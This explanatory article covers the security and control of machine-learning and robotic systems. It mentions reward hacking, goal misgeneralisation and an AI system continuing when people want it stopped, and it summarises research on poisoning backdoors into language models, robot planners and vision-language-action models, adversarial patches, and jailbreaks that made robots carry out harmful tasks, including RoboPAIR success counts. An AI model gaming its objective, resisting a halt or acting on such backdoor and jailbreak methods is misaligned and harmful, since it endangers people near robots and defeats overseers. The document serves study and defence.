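# Security and Control of Machine Learning and Robotic Systems

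## What can go wrong with a learning system or robot, and what safeguards exist?

Machine learning produces software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Such programs filter email, answer questions in chat windows and, increasingly, steer robots. The security and control of these systems is the study of how they go wrong, whether by accident or because someone intends it, and of how people can prevent failures, detect them, halt the system and repair it. The subject draws on computer security and the older discipline of machine safety. It also covers a newer concern, that a capable AI system might keep going when the people responsible for it want it to stop.

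This section covers robots and chatbots together because similar models now run both. Somebody has to act on a chatbot's bad answer before it has a physical effect, but a robot's output goes to its motors, where an error can cause a collision that nobody can undo.

### From recorded data to a moving machine

Suppose a worker tells a warehouse robot to bring the blue cart to dock four, and the robot finds the cart, plans a route through the aisles and hauls it there. Real machines are close to this. In June 2026 Amazon introduced a version of its Proteus robot that takes orders in everyday language. The older Proteus works in 25 of the company's US fulfilment centres and moves carts that can weigh close to 400 kilograms. Amazon was still testing the new version in its labs and plans to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027. Nomagic already runs a learned model in live warehouses, and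 the company says this has halved the number of human interventions caused by the robots, according to *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026).

The maker of the example robot collects recordings of people driving carts by remote control, each with the camera images, the spoken order and the movements that followed. Because such recordings are expensive, the maker starts from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company has already trained on text and images, many of them from the internet. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until that output is close to the recorded movements. If the robot has a rule about going round pallets, nobody wrote it down. It exists as a pattern across a very large set of numbers, so inspecting the finished product reveals little. Deployment means copying the weights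 to the robot, or to a server that the robot reaches over a network, and connecting them to cameras, microphone and motors.

At work, the robot runs a loop of sensing, planning and moving. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (the title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of literature survey), divide a robot that runs on foundation models into seven components and write five of them as functions that feed one another:

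- Perception turns the surroundings *s* into an observation, *o* = P(*s*).
- Planning combines the instruction *u* with the observations so far into a plan, *p* = G(*u*, *o*).
- The policy picks the next action, *a* = Π(*o*, *p*).
- Kinematics control converts the action into commands that the wheels and joints can physically follow, *c* = K(*a*, *x*), where *x* is the robot's current state.
- Execution moves the hardware, so that the new state is E(*x*, *c*).

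The other two components are middleware, which carries messages between the parts, and the external infrastructure of cloud services, memory and software updates. Each function uses the output of earlier ones, so even a flawless planner will produce a bad plan from a bad observation. The damage can also grow, because a small error at one step changes what the robot sees at the next (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*).

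In some designs, a language model writes a plan as text and a conventional controller carries it out. A person or another program can read the plan before the robot moves. A vision-language-action model, such as Google's Gemini Robotics or the openly available OpenVLA, does both jobs, turning camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. It may never produce a written plan, so a hidden fault can affect the robot's movements without this check.

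### Where somebody can interfere

On the warehouse robot there are five obvious places to interfere.

| Point | On the warehouse robot | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Driving recordings and downloaded material | A chance to add or change data before training | A fault in every robot that runs the model |
| Inputs | Whatever the cameras and microphone pick up | Presence in the building, or permission to give orders | A misread scene or a false order |
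| Network access | Links between robot, warehouse server and cloud | A way onto the network, or a stolen password | False commands and readings, with the model untouched |
| Stored weights | The model file on the robot or server | Permission to read or overwrite the file | A working copy of the model, or an altered model in place of the real one |
| Stop control | The button, the stop signal and the software behind them | Access to the control circuit or the software | A robot that fails to halt, or one that halts whenever the attacker likes |

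Liu and colleagues use a more detailed scheme with twelve entry points and classify each attack by the first boundary it crosses. If a false notice on a wall causes the robot to drive into a rack, the entry point is the notice, even though the harm comes from the robot's movement. This is a sensible rule for anyone who has to fix the problem, because new brakes would not remove the notice.

Describing an attack requires a threat model as well as an entry point. A threat model is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can reach. Calling a system secure means little without one, because a robot that is secure against every visitor may still be vulnerable to the technician who services it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued as AI 100-2, provides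 the nearest thing to a common vocabulary. It classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The two types of system are predictive AI, which sorts or forecasts, and generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

Their taxonomy lists four attacker goals. An availability breakdown denies other people use of the system. An integrity violation makes the system act against its purpose and in line with the attacker's. A privacy compromise extracts restricted information, such as training data or weights. Misuse enablement, which they add for generative systems, gets around the owner's limits on use. Attackers' knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know the whole system, to black-box, where they know little or nothing and may only be able to send queries. Black-box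 attacks are the most practical, and secrecy gives only partial protection against them because attacks developed on an openly available model sometimes work on a closed one. For robots, Liu and colleagues also count physical proximity as a dimension of access.

Three attackers show how much the answer depends on these details.

A data supplier sells driving recordings to the robot's maker and wants the robots to pass their acceptance tests but misbehave later. The supplier may have access to nothing but the training data. It can use data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the trained system behaves as the attacker wishes. Poisoning a small share of the data can be enough. Ideally for the supplier, this would create a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. But the trigger has to appear in the warehouse, and Vassilev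 and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs. Gong and colleagues find that attacks that corrupt the model often succeed and barely disturb normal work, but typically assume white-box access and control of the training process, which is more than a supplier who only delivers files would have.

A passer-by, such as a delivery driver, has no password and knows nothing about the model, but can change what the robot's camera sees. One possible attack is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. Another is prompt injection, text placed in material a model reads, which the model then follows as if its user had written it. The two can look alike to someone watching the robot, but they need different remedies. An object that makes the camera image misleading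 calls for more robust perception. Prompt injection works even when the robot reads a notice perfectly, so the robot needs a rule about whose instructions to follow. Vassilev and colleagues trace prompt injection to the design of language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel.

The dishonest user is a worker who is authorised to give the robot orders but wants it to do something its maker has ruled out. Such a user can try a jailbreak, a request worded or arranged so that a model does what it was trained to refuse. Even if the model agrees, the attack succeeds only if the planner turns the request into a suitable plan and the machine can physically carry it out, according to Liu and colleagues. Many attacks that work on text fail at one of these two steps. The attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack produced the intended behaviour, is therefore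 too high if researchers count every answer that is not a refusal as a success. The rate can also be too low, because some robots refuse in words but perform the unsafe movement anyway, as Gong and colleagues describe.

### Misuse, tampering and loss of control

Misuse occurs when a person, such as a dishonest user, uses a working system to cause harm. Tampering occurs when a person, such as a data supplier, alters the system or its inputs. Loss of control occurs when human oversight no longer constrains what an AI system does, which can happen without anyone intending harm. These categories can overlap, as when somebody retrains a model to remove its refusals in order to misuse it. They are still worth separating because they need different safeguards. Checking workers' permissions does nothing about a poisoned dataset, and neither permission checks nor data checks help if the stop button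 fails.

The NIST taxonomy covers misuse and tampering. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave out failures caused by design flaws without an adversary, so anyone who relies on the taxonomy alone will miss much of what could lead to loss of control. Gong and colleagues include such failures under misalignment, in which a model pursues a goal its makers did not intend. One form is reward hacking, where the system maximises an easily measured stand-in for the real task, such as by setting off the sensor that registers a delivery without making the delivery. Another is goal misgeneralisation, which researchers demonstrated in the video game CoinRun. They trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the end of the level, and when they moved the coin, the program ran skilfully to the end and ignored it. A warehouse robot could fail in the same way if the right cart had stood nearest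 the door in every training recording. That would be a nuisance but not yet a loss of control, as long as a worker could see the mistake and halt the machine.

### Random faults and deliberate opponents

Traditional safety engineering treats failure as a matter of chance. If a robot has two obstacle sensors that each miss a person once in a thousand passes, and the misses are independent, both will fail together about once in a million passes. An engineer can then decide whether that rate is acceptable. Security engineering assumes an opponent who will look for something that fools both sensors at once, so the misses can't be treated as independent and the one-in-a-million estimate no longer holds.

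Software guards have the same problem. Many monitors for robots are themselves language or vision-language models, and Gong and colleagues warn that a single jailbreak might get past both the monitor and the model it watches. They suggest "asymmetric monitoring", in which the monitor is built to fail in different ways from the model. This is a good principle, but they list it as an open problem.

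Researchers define safety and security differently. Liu and colleagues reserve "security" for protection against intentional adversaries, while their use of "safety" also covers unintentional failures of perception, planning or control. Gong and colleagues extend security to "failure-inducing conditions" and treat safety as a physical consequence. The narrower use of "security" is more helpful to people responding to an incident because it separates accidents from attacks. If a robot hits a rack because its lens is dirty, cleaning the lens fixes the problem, but someone who deliberately caused the same perception failure is likely to try again.

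### Safeguards that prevent, detect, stop and repair

Prevention means keeping faults and intruders out. The publisher of a dataset can post a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and the robot's maker can check it after downloading. This catches a file replaced along the way, but not one that the supplier poisoned before computing the hash. Makers can also use adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data so that the model learns to handle them, though this sometimes reduces its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Vassilev and colleagues state that the widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs comparable to those for encryption, and that developers adopt defences largely because they appear to work.

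Detection is a second line of defence, but reliably detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly, so a detector does not avoid the original problem. On robots, detection mostly means runtime guardrails, which are programs that monitor for failures and block or correct an action before the motors execute it. By then, sensing and reasoning have already shaped the decision, and there may be little time left to intervene.

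Overrides, emergency stops and kill switches are different controls, though people use the terms loosely. An override is a person changing or taking over what a system is doing while it runs. For example, the worker sends the robot down another aisle or steers it by hand, and it keeps working. An emergency stop is a control on or near a machine that brings it to a safe halt, such as a red button on the robot's side. Engineers sort these stops into categories by when the motors lose power. A kill switch shuts down a whole model, service or fleet, usually from a distance. It reaches every robot at once, even those with nobody nearby, but switching off a model does not necessarily stop the robots that rely on it. If a robot is hauling a heavy cart when its cloud model stops responding, it still needs something on board to brake it. Attackers can also target stop controls, and Liu and colleagues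 include halting and safety shutdown among their twelve entry points. An attacker who can freeze a fleet can close the warehouse without making any robot do anything dangerous.

A monitor may block a robot's bad movement, but, as Gong and colleagues observe, the poisoned model behind it continues to produce more. To remove the cause, the maker might restore an earlier copy of the weights or retrain on clean data. Both require knowing when the problem began, which takes records of where the data came from, which updates were released and what the robot did. These records are often incomplete, inaccessible or too revealing to share, particularly when the robot has been filming people at work.

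### Which parts researchers have studied

Gong and colleagues reviewed 96 papers selected from an initial 290. The best-studied parts of the robot are the foundation model and the loop it drives, especially planning and policy. For the model, they list 25 studies of security risks and seven of safeguards. For the loop, they list eleven security safeguards, of which ten are runtime guardrails and one concerns middleware. Only one study targets kinematics control, and it is about privacy. Fewer studies cover governance or supporting systems such as cloud services and supply chains, and privacy receives less attention than security in every area. Only two studies address misalignment, both from 2022, and neither is about a robot that runs on a foundation model.

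Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences, collected up to August 2026. Perception and the interface that turns decisions into actions each appear in 29 of the attack records. Memory and other stored context appear in two, although a false memory could mislead a robot on many later jobs. The surveys' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Liu and colleagues used the earlier survey as a main source of papers. They also caution that such counts measure researchers' attention, not danger in the field.

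Even in heavily studied areas, results are hard to combine because most evaluations use simulation, standard datasets or a few kinds of robot, and research groups tend to use their own tests and measures of success. When Gong and colleagues compared how well attacks and defences worked, they could only rate them "high", "medium" or "low".

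## How can training data be corrupted, and can the damage be found?

The data supplier in the warehouse example could poison the robot's model because it provided the training data. Anyone whose web page ends up in a developer's training data has a similar opportunity. Researchers now know roughly how many poisoned documents some of these attacks require, but they know less about how to find those documents afterwards.

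### What poisoning can achieve

The crudest kind of poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. If a supplier mislabels enough driving recordings, the warehouse robot will make mistakes everywhere. Its maker will notice this in an ordinary accuracy test, which runs the model on examples held back from training and counts the correct answers.

Targeted poisoning changes the result only for cases the attacker has chosen. The robot might misread the labels of one particular customer and handle everything else correctly. An accuracy test reveals this only if it includes that customer's labels, and even then a few wrong answers among thousands look like normal error.

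A backdoor is even harder to notice because test examples resemble ordinary data and so don't contain the trigger. A model with a backdoor can therefore score as well as a clean one.

*Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one poisoned example can plant a backdoor in a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one input is zero in every clean example. The clean data then contain no information about its weight, so one poisoned example can set it. On clean inputs that weight is multiplied by zero, so the poisoned model gives exactly the same answers as a clean one, and no accuracy test on clean data could tell them apart.

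The proof also covers inputs that do vary in the clean data. The attacker then needs an estimate of how much they vary, but not the data themselves. The harm to ordinary predictions stays limited. The more the clean data vary, though, the more extreme the poisoned example has to be, so a check for outliers might catch it. The authors conjecture that one example is enough for any machine learning model, but have proved this only for linear regression and linear classification.

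### Where untrusted data gets in

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, a long first stage of training on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Carlini and colleagues (2023) estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that a dataset takes from Wikipedia. Altering that much would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset.

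Corruption in a shared dataset or downloaded model spreads further because many teams reuse the same files. A team that downloads a model usually can't inspect everything that went into it. Developers also often hire outside contractors to write or label examples for later training, and an attacker could become one of them, although researchers have studied this route less than attacks through the web.

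User feedback is untrusted data too if a system learns from it. In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay quickly changed its behaviour through their conversations with it. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists Tay among four main cases. Another is the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that places manipulated content on open sites, including some language editions of Wikipedia. This is good evidence that somebody is putting material where AI developers may collect it, but weaker evidence that the material has changed any model's weights. A model may also look up such a page while answering a question, but that leaves the weights unchanged and is closer to prompt injection.

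### The 250-document study

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which reported what was then the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining. The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, which came to about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount.

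The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a particular phrase and write normally otherwise. The team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors can be measured only after further training.

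They measured perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. They compared the perplexity of the models' output on 300 test passages with and without the phrase, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed at every size.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The attack still worked on the largest model, although the documents' share of the data was more than 20 times smaller.

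Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. At that rate, and with documents of the same average length, an attacker would need about 7,000 documents for the smallest model in the 2025 study and about 155,000 for the largest. Large models would then be safer because they train on more data. They lose that protection if the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents. They may even be easier targets, since their developers collect text from more places that an attacker can reach, while the number of poisoned documents needed stays the same. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which could offset the dilution by clean data.

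The pattern also held for a different behaviour. The team took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

Producing gibberish or switching to German is a mild consequence. In its own account of the work, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result extends to larger models or to more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety rules, which earlier research had found harder to implant. Souly and colleagues did test a harmful behaviour during fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage that adapts a pretrained model to a job. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise.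 Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which is harder than putting a page on the web.

The study also does not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the safety training developers do before release. The team did not test this and considers earlier results inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor survived two common kinds of later training, but their larger models were trained on less data than is usual for their size. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors persisted more often in larger models, but they had not planted the backdoors in pretraining.

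The study shows that planting a simple backdoor takes few documents, but not that a stranger with a website can put a dangerous backdoor into a finished product. Anthropic adds that the main limit on attackers was whether a developer would collect their pages at all, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could always make that page longer.

### Hidden triggers in robot planners

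A robot's planner can have a backdoor even when the large model behind it is clean. Many robots send their requests to a general-purpose language model on a central server, together with a small set of numbers that developers have tuned for the robot's job. In *MuTRAP*, a study from Binghamton University, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) attacked only those numbers. Their attacker either supplies the tuning data or has access to the tuning process, but can't tamper with the central model or the robot.

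The team tested seven language models with up to 8 billion weights, testing each with two triggers. When a trigger was present, the planner wrote the complete harmful plan in 97.3% to 100% of trials. Without one, it behaved safely at least 99.4% of the time. These figures count written plans, not physical harm. The team also had a real robot arm carry out one such plan with a toy knife and a toy hand, which shows that the hardware can do it but not how reliably.

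Most of the experiments poisoned a tenth of the tuning examples. A dishonest supplier could realistically poison that share, but an outsider could expect to control far less of a dataset from the web.

The attack was hard to detect from the robot's ordinary work. In a household simulator, the average success rate over six tasks rose slightly in all five models tested, for example from 68.8% to 70.7% with Llama-2-7B. Success rates on individual tasks changed much more. The same model fell from 96.9% to 61.5% on working at a computer and rose from 4.7% to 50.8% on watching television. These large changes make the averages weak evidence that the attack has no side effects, but a tester looking at the averages would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

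The Binghamton group has also built a detector, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), which uses a second language model as a judge that can halt the robot. The detector first removes from the description of the room every object that the plan doesn't involve. The judge then checks the plan one action at a time, with an updated record of where things are and what has happened to them. Tracking these changes matters when harmless-looking steps add up to harm, as when a robot puts medicine in a box and later throws the box away.

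To test it, the team took 750 harmless household plans and inserted harmful behaviours into copies of them, drawing on 91 they had written by hand. They tried six language models as judges. When the judges read each whole plan at once, at least 90% of every model's alarms were correct. The share of harmful plans they caught varied far more, from 50.7% with Microsoft's Phi-4 to 95.5% with xAI's Grok-3-mini.

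The step-by-step method helped the weaker judges catch more harmful plans, particularly when the harmful steps were far apart, but it made the stronger judges worse. Grok-3-mini caught about as many harmful plans as before, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 92.9% to 68.9%. Some judges raised the alarm when the robot merely approached a bin or threw away clean towels. False alarms would be a bigger problem in real use, where almost every plan is harmless and even a small error rate could produce more false alarms than true ones.

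All six judges are older models, and current ones might do better. PROTEA's design also limits it. It needs a written plan, which a vision-language-action model may never produce, and a judge that nobody has tampered with. It detects harmful plans but not backdoors, so the planner stays poisoned.

### Records, filters and searches

Provenance records list where each item of data came from, who changed it and when it entered the training set. They can't show that a document is harmless, because a poisoned web page can have an accurate record. They are most useful once somebody has found a bad item, because the developer can then look up everything else from the same source and every model trained on it. Hershkovitz recommends that government agencies require such records from the moment someone creates a dataset or model, since adding them just before deployment is too late.

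Filtering removes suspicious items before training, when false alarms matter less than they do on a working robot. The largest model in the 250-document study trained on the equivalent of about 155 million documents the length of the poisoned ones. A filter that wrongly discarded one in a thousand would lose 155,000 good documents, which a developer could easily spare. The filter might not need to catch every poisoned document either. In that study, 100 were too few for the attack to work, so removing 150 of the 250 could have been enough, at least until the attacker added more.

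Recognising the poisoned items is harder. Random gibberish is easy to spot, but Hershkovitz notes that screening tools struggle with samples designed to look valid. Souly and colleagues also cite Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), who made a model learn responses to certain prompts without those prompts or responses appearing in the training data. In such a case, searching the data for the bad behaviour would find nothing.

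A developer can instead search the finished model for triggers. Some tools look for words with an unusually strong link to one fixed output. Others try to recover poisoned text that the model has memorised and reconstruct the trigger from it. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that both approaches assume a single dominant trigger, and that spreading the backdoor over many triggers weakens the signal. Their attack still worked at least 98.1% of the time with 20 triggers. Their argument is plausible, but they left formal tests of defences to later work.

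*Silent Sabotage* (Yang, 2026) describes a backdoor triggered by a rare sequence of the robot's own past actions rather than by anything in the input. It can make the robot stop or collide with something, and in simulation the attack almost always succeeded. The attacker plants the backdoor by changing the instructions given to the language model that controls the robot, so searching for trigger words or checking the training data probably wouldn't find it. The defence here is to control who can edit those instructions.

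### Retraining on clean data

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor even if no one has found it. When Souly and colleagues continued training models backdoored to switch to German on clean text, the attack success rate slowly fell. How quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the original training, even though all the backdoors had worked almost perfectly before the clean training. A developer therefore can't tell in advance how much clean training is enough.

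Robot makers often fine-tune a downloaded model on their own recordings, but this may not remove a backdoor planted before the model's release. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that backdoor attacks on vision-language-action models still succeeded after fine-tuning, at average rates of 91.0% in simulation and 79.8% on a real robot.

Retraining from scratch on clean data is more reliable, but it is expensive, and the developer still has to know which data are clean.

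### A guarantee from many small models

One defence works without identifying any poisoned item. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains a small model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each item to a part based only on the item's content, so adding a poisoned item doesn't move the others and affects only one model.

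Suppose the ensemble has to identify a road sign. For one picture, 161 sub-models vote for "stop" and 60 vote for "yield", the next most popular answer. In the worst case, each poisoned item turns one "stop" vote into a "yield" vote, which reduces the lead by two. After 50 poisoned items, "stop" still wins by 111 to 110, but a 51st could reverse the result.

In general, the number of poisoned items that cannot change the answer is

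⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2⌋,

where *n*₁ is the number of votes for the winner and *n*₂ the number for the runner-up. The term *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would not, and the brackets mean rounding down. In the road sign example the result is 50 either way.

The formula counts each item the attacker adds or deletes as one change. Altering an existing item counts as two, because it amounts to deleting the old version and adding a new one, possibly in a different part. The guarantee for 50 changes therefore covers only 25 altered items.

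It also applies to backdoors. For a picture that contains a trigger, the vote count gives a number of poisoned items too small to have changed the answer for that exact picture. It offers no protection if the altered picture would also fool a model trained on clean data.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, since each sub-model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column shows how many items could be added or deleted with the ensemble's answer still guaranteed correct for at least half of the test images.

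| Dataset | Training images | Sub-models | Accuracy of one sub-model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

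The guarantee cannot exceed half the number of sub-models, so a strong guarantee needs many of them. But on the harder datasets, adding sub-models made each one so inaccurate that both the overall accuracy and the guarantee got worse. Much less accuracy is lost if the attacker can change only the labels, because every sub-model can then learn from all the images without their labels. An ensemble of 50 sub-models reached 90.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 while withstanding 25 changed labels.

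Using many sub-models can take less computing time than their number suggests. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, made the sub-models narrower as their number grew and tested them on 1.28 million small images. Training one ordinary model took 5.3 hours, while training 16 narrow ones took 2.9 hours in total. Answering took about six to eight times as long with the 16 models as with the single model, depending on how many images they handled at once, because every sub-model has to process each image.

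None of this transfers easily to a large language model. Even if every sub-model agreed, a guarantee against 250 added documents would require about 500 sub-models, each trained on about one five-hundredth of the text. The method also relies on the sub-models voting among a short list of possible answers, but essays and robot movements are not chosen from such a list.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

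The voting guarantee assumes that the attacker changes only the data and that the developer trains the model honestly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) considers a customer who pays a dishonest outside company to train a model. It proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the company can plant backdoors that are impossible to detect in any practical amount of time.

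Their first result is about a customer who can only send inputs to the model and look at its answers. It relies on digital signatures, which let a computer check who issued a file. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one. The dishonest company can build a model whose backdoor is triggered only by inputs that carry a valid signature. The customer would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which this model differs from the honest version.

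More precisely, let *M* be the honest model, *M*′ the one with the backdoor, and *T* any efficient test that answers "backdoor" or "clean". The proof says that

|Pr[*T* answers "backdoor" for *M*′] − Pr[*T* answers "backdoor" for *M*]|

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the secret key gets longer. The test does essentially no better than guessing. This works for any model, and seeing some inputs that open the backdoor doesn't help anyone make new ones.

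In the second result, the customer has much more information, including all the weights and the training data. Some backdoors remain undetectable even then. The company inserts them by following the normal training procedure and tampering only with its random numbers. The proof covers only particular ways of training fairly simple networks, and nobody has shown that the same holds for today's large language models or vision-language-action models.

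These results rule out a general test that efficiently finds every backdoor, but some backdoors may still be easy to find. The attacker in the proofs controls the whole training process, while someone who posts 250 documents online doesn't. A scanner may well catch clumsier attacks, but a clean scan can't prove that a model from an untrusted company is safe.

Some defences against a backdoor don't require detecting it. A customer can train the model independently, or demand proof that the company followed an agreed procedure and generated its random numbers honestly. Ordinary further training is less dependable, because a backdoor can be built to survive it, as Goldwasser and colleagues showed. They also describe adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, which can neutralise a trigger that changes the input only slightly. The customer has to know roughly how large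 that change could be, because the backdoor may still work if the change is larger than expected.

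## How can inputs make a sound system misbehave?

An attacker who can change what a model's camera or microphone picks up can make the model fail without touching it or its training data. This can happen even if the model was trained honestly on clean data and has no backdoor trigger.

### A small change that alters the answer

To a classifier, a picture is a long list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. If *f* is the classifier and *x* the original picture, an adversarial example is a second picture *x*′ for which

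‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε and *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*).

The double bars stand for the size of the change, and ε is the largest change allowed. Two common measures of size are the largest change to any single number and the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The bound is essential because without it, the attacker could replace a photograph of a stop sign with one of a yield sign, and the model's new answer would be correct. For a vision-language-action model, the output that changes is a movement instead of a label.

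Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) gave a simple explanation of why such examples exist in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A linear model's output is a weighted total of its inputs. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker shifts each of an image's 150,528 numbers by 1/255, one brightness step in an ordinary image file, always in the direction that raises the total. Nobody would see the difference, but the total would rise by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. Shifts of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only about 0.015. A model can therefore work well on grainy images and still fail on a carefully chosen change. Deep networks aren't linear, but for small changes in input, many are close enough to linear for the argument to apply.

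Another explanation is that models pick up real information that people can't see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) altered pictures so that a model mistook, for example, a dog for a cat, and then labelled each picture with the model's mistaken answer. A new model trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures recognised ordinary pictures far better than chance. The faint patterns added to the dogs must therefore also occur in real cats. Because such patterns help with ordinary pictures, training for accuracy alone is unlikely to stop a model from using them.

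An attacker who knows the model's weights can calculate which changes to an image will work, and black-box attacks, which don't require the weights, are also possible. But precisely adjusting an image's 150,528 pixel values also requires altering the image after the camera captures it and before it reaches the model, which usually means breaking into the robot's software. A passer-by without that access has to change the scene in front of the camera.

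### Printed patches in front of a robot's camera

An attacker can place a printed patch or a specially patterned object where the camera will see it. The patch can be conspicuous. It covers only part of the picture, but the attacker can change the colours within that part as much as they like. It has to keep working as the robot moves and its view changes.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who sees only the beginning of a job and then places one fixed patch in the scene. The attacker can't alter the weights or the robot's controller, but can query the model and use some information from inside it. A delivery driver might manage this if the warehouse robot ran an openly available model such as OpenVLA, because the driver could study a copy elsewhere. The attack doesn't cover models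 that the attacker can only query.

The simulated tests of OpenVLA covered four groups of ten tasks, with 100 runs per task. When the attacker had seen the first 30 camera frames, the robot failed 81.0% of the time on average, ranging from 72.8% to 90.7% across the groups. With only ten frames, the average was 58.7%. A second model, Hume, failed in 82.2% to 86.3% of trials after 30 frames. All these figures include failures that would have happened without the attack.

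The physical trials are easier to interpret because they include a baseline without the patch. The researchers ran OpenVLA on a real arm and repeated each of two tasks 50 times under each condition. The patch reduced the success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other. If every failed trial counts as a successful attack, as in the simulation, the attack succeeded in 88% and 92% of trials, but the arm also failed 28% and 42% of the time without the patch.

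This is a large effect, but the experiment involved one arm, an overhead camera and a patch that roughly faced the camera. A mobile robot's camera would view the patch from changing distances and angles. The attack also made the arm fail without letting the attacker choose how it moved. In a warehouse, such failures could cause dropped goods and stoppages, but a collision only by chance.

### Jailbreaks that end in movement

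To jailbreak a robot, an attacker needs only permission to give it orders, or a chance to speak to it if it obeys anyone. Most chatbot jailbreaks aim to obtain forbidden text. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) examines whether jailbreaks can also produce forbidden actions.

The researchers tested three systems: Dolphins, a self-driving model; the Jackal, a wheeled robot with GPT-4o as its planner; and the Go2, a commercial robot dog that used GPT-3.5. For each system they chose seven harmful tasks, such as hitting a pedestrian or blocking an emergency exit, and tried each method five times per task. The methods were a direct request, two kinds of fixed rewording, an automated search designed for chatbots, and RoboPAIR, a version of that search adapted to robots. The table shows how many of the 35 attempts succeeded for each method on each system.

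| System | Attacker's access | What counted as success | Direct request | Fixed rewordings | Chatbot search | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | Everything, including the weights | A dangerous driving plan for a video clip | 5 | 35 and 33 | 9 | 35 |
| Jackal | The planner and its instructions, but not the lower-level controls | Actions that carried out the task | 1 | 32 and 30 | 5 | 35 |
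| Go2 | Queries only | The dog physically doing what was asked | 3 | 34 and 31 | 17 | 35 |

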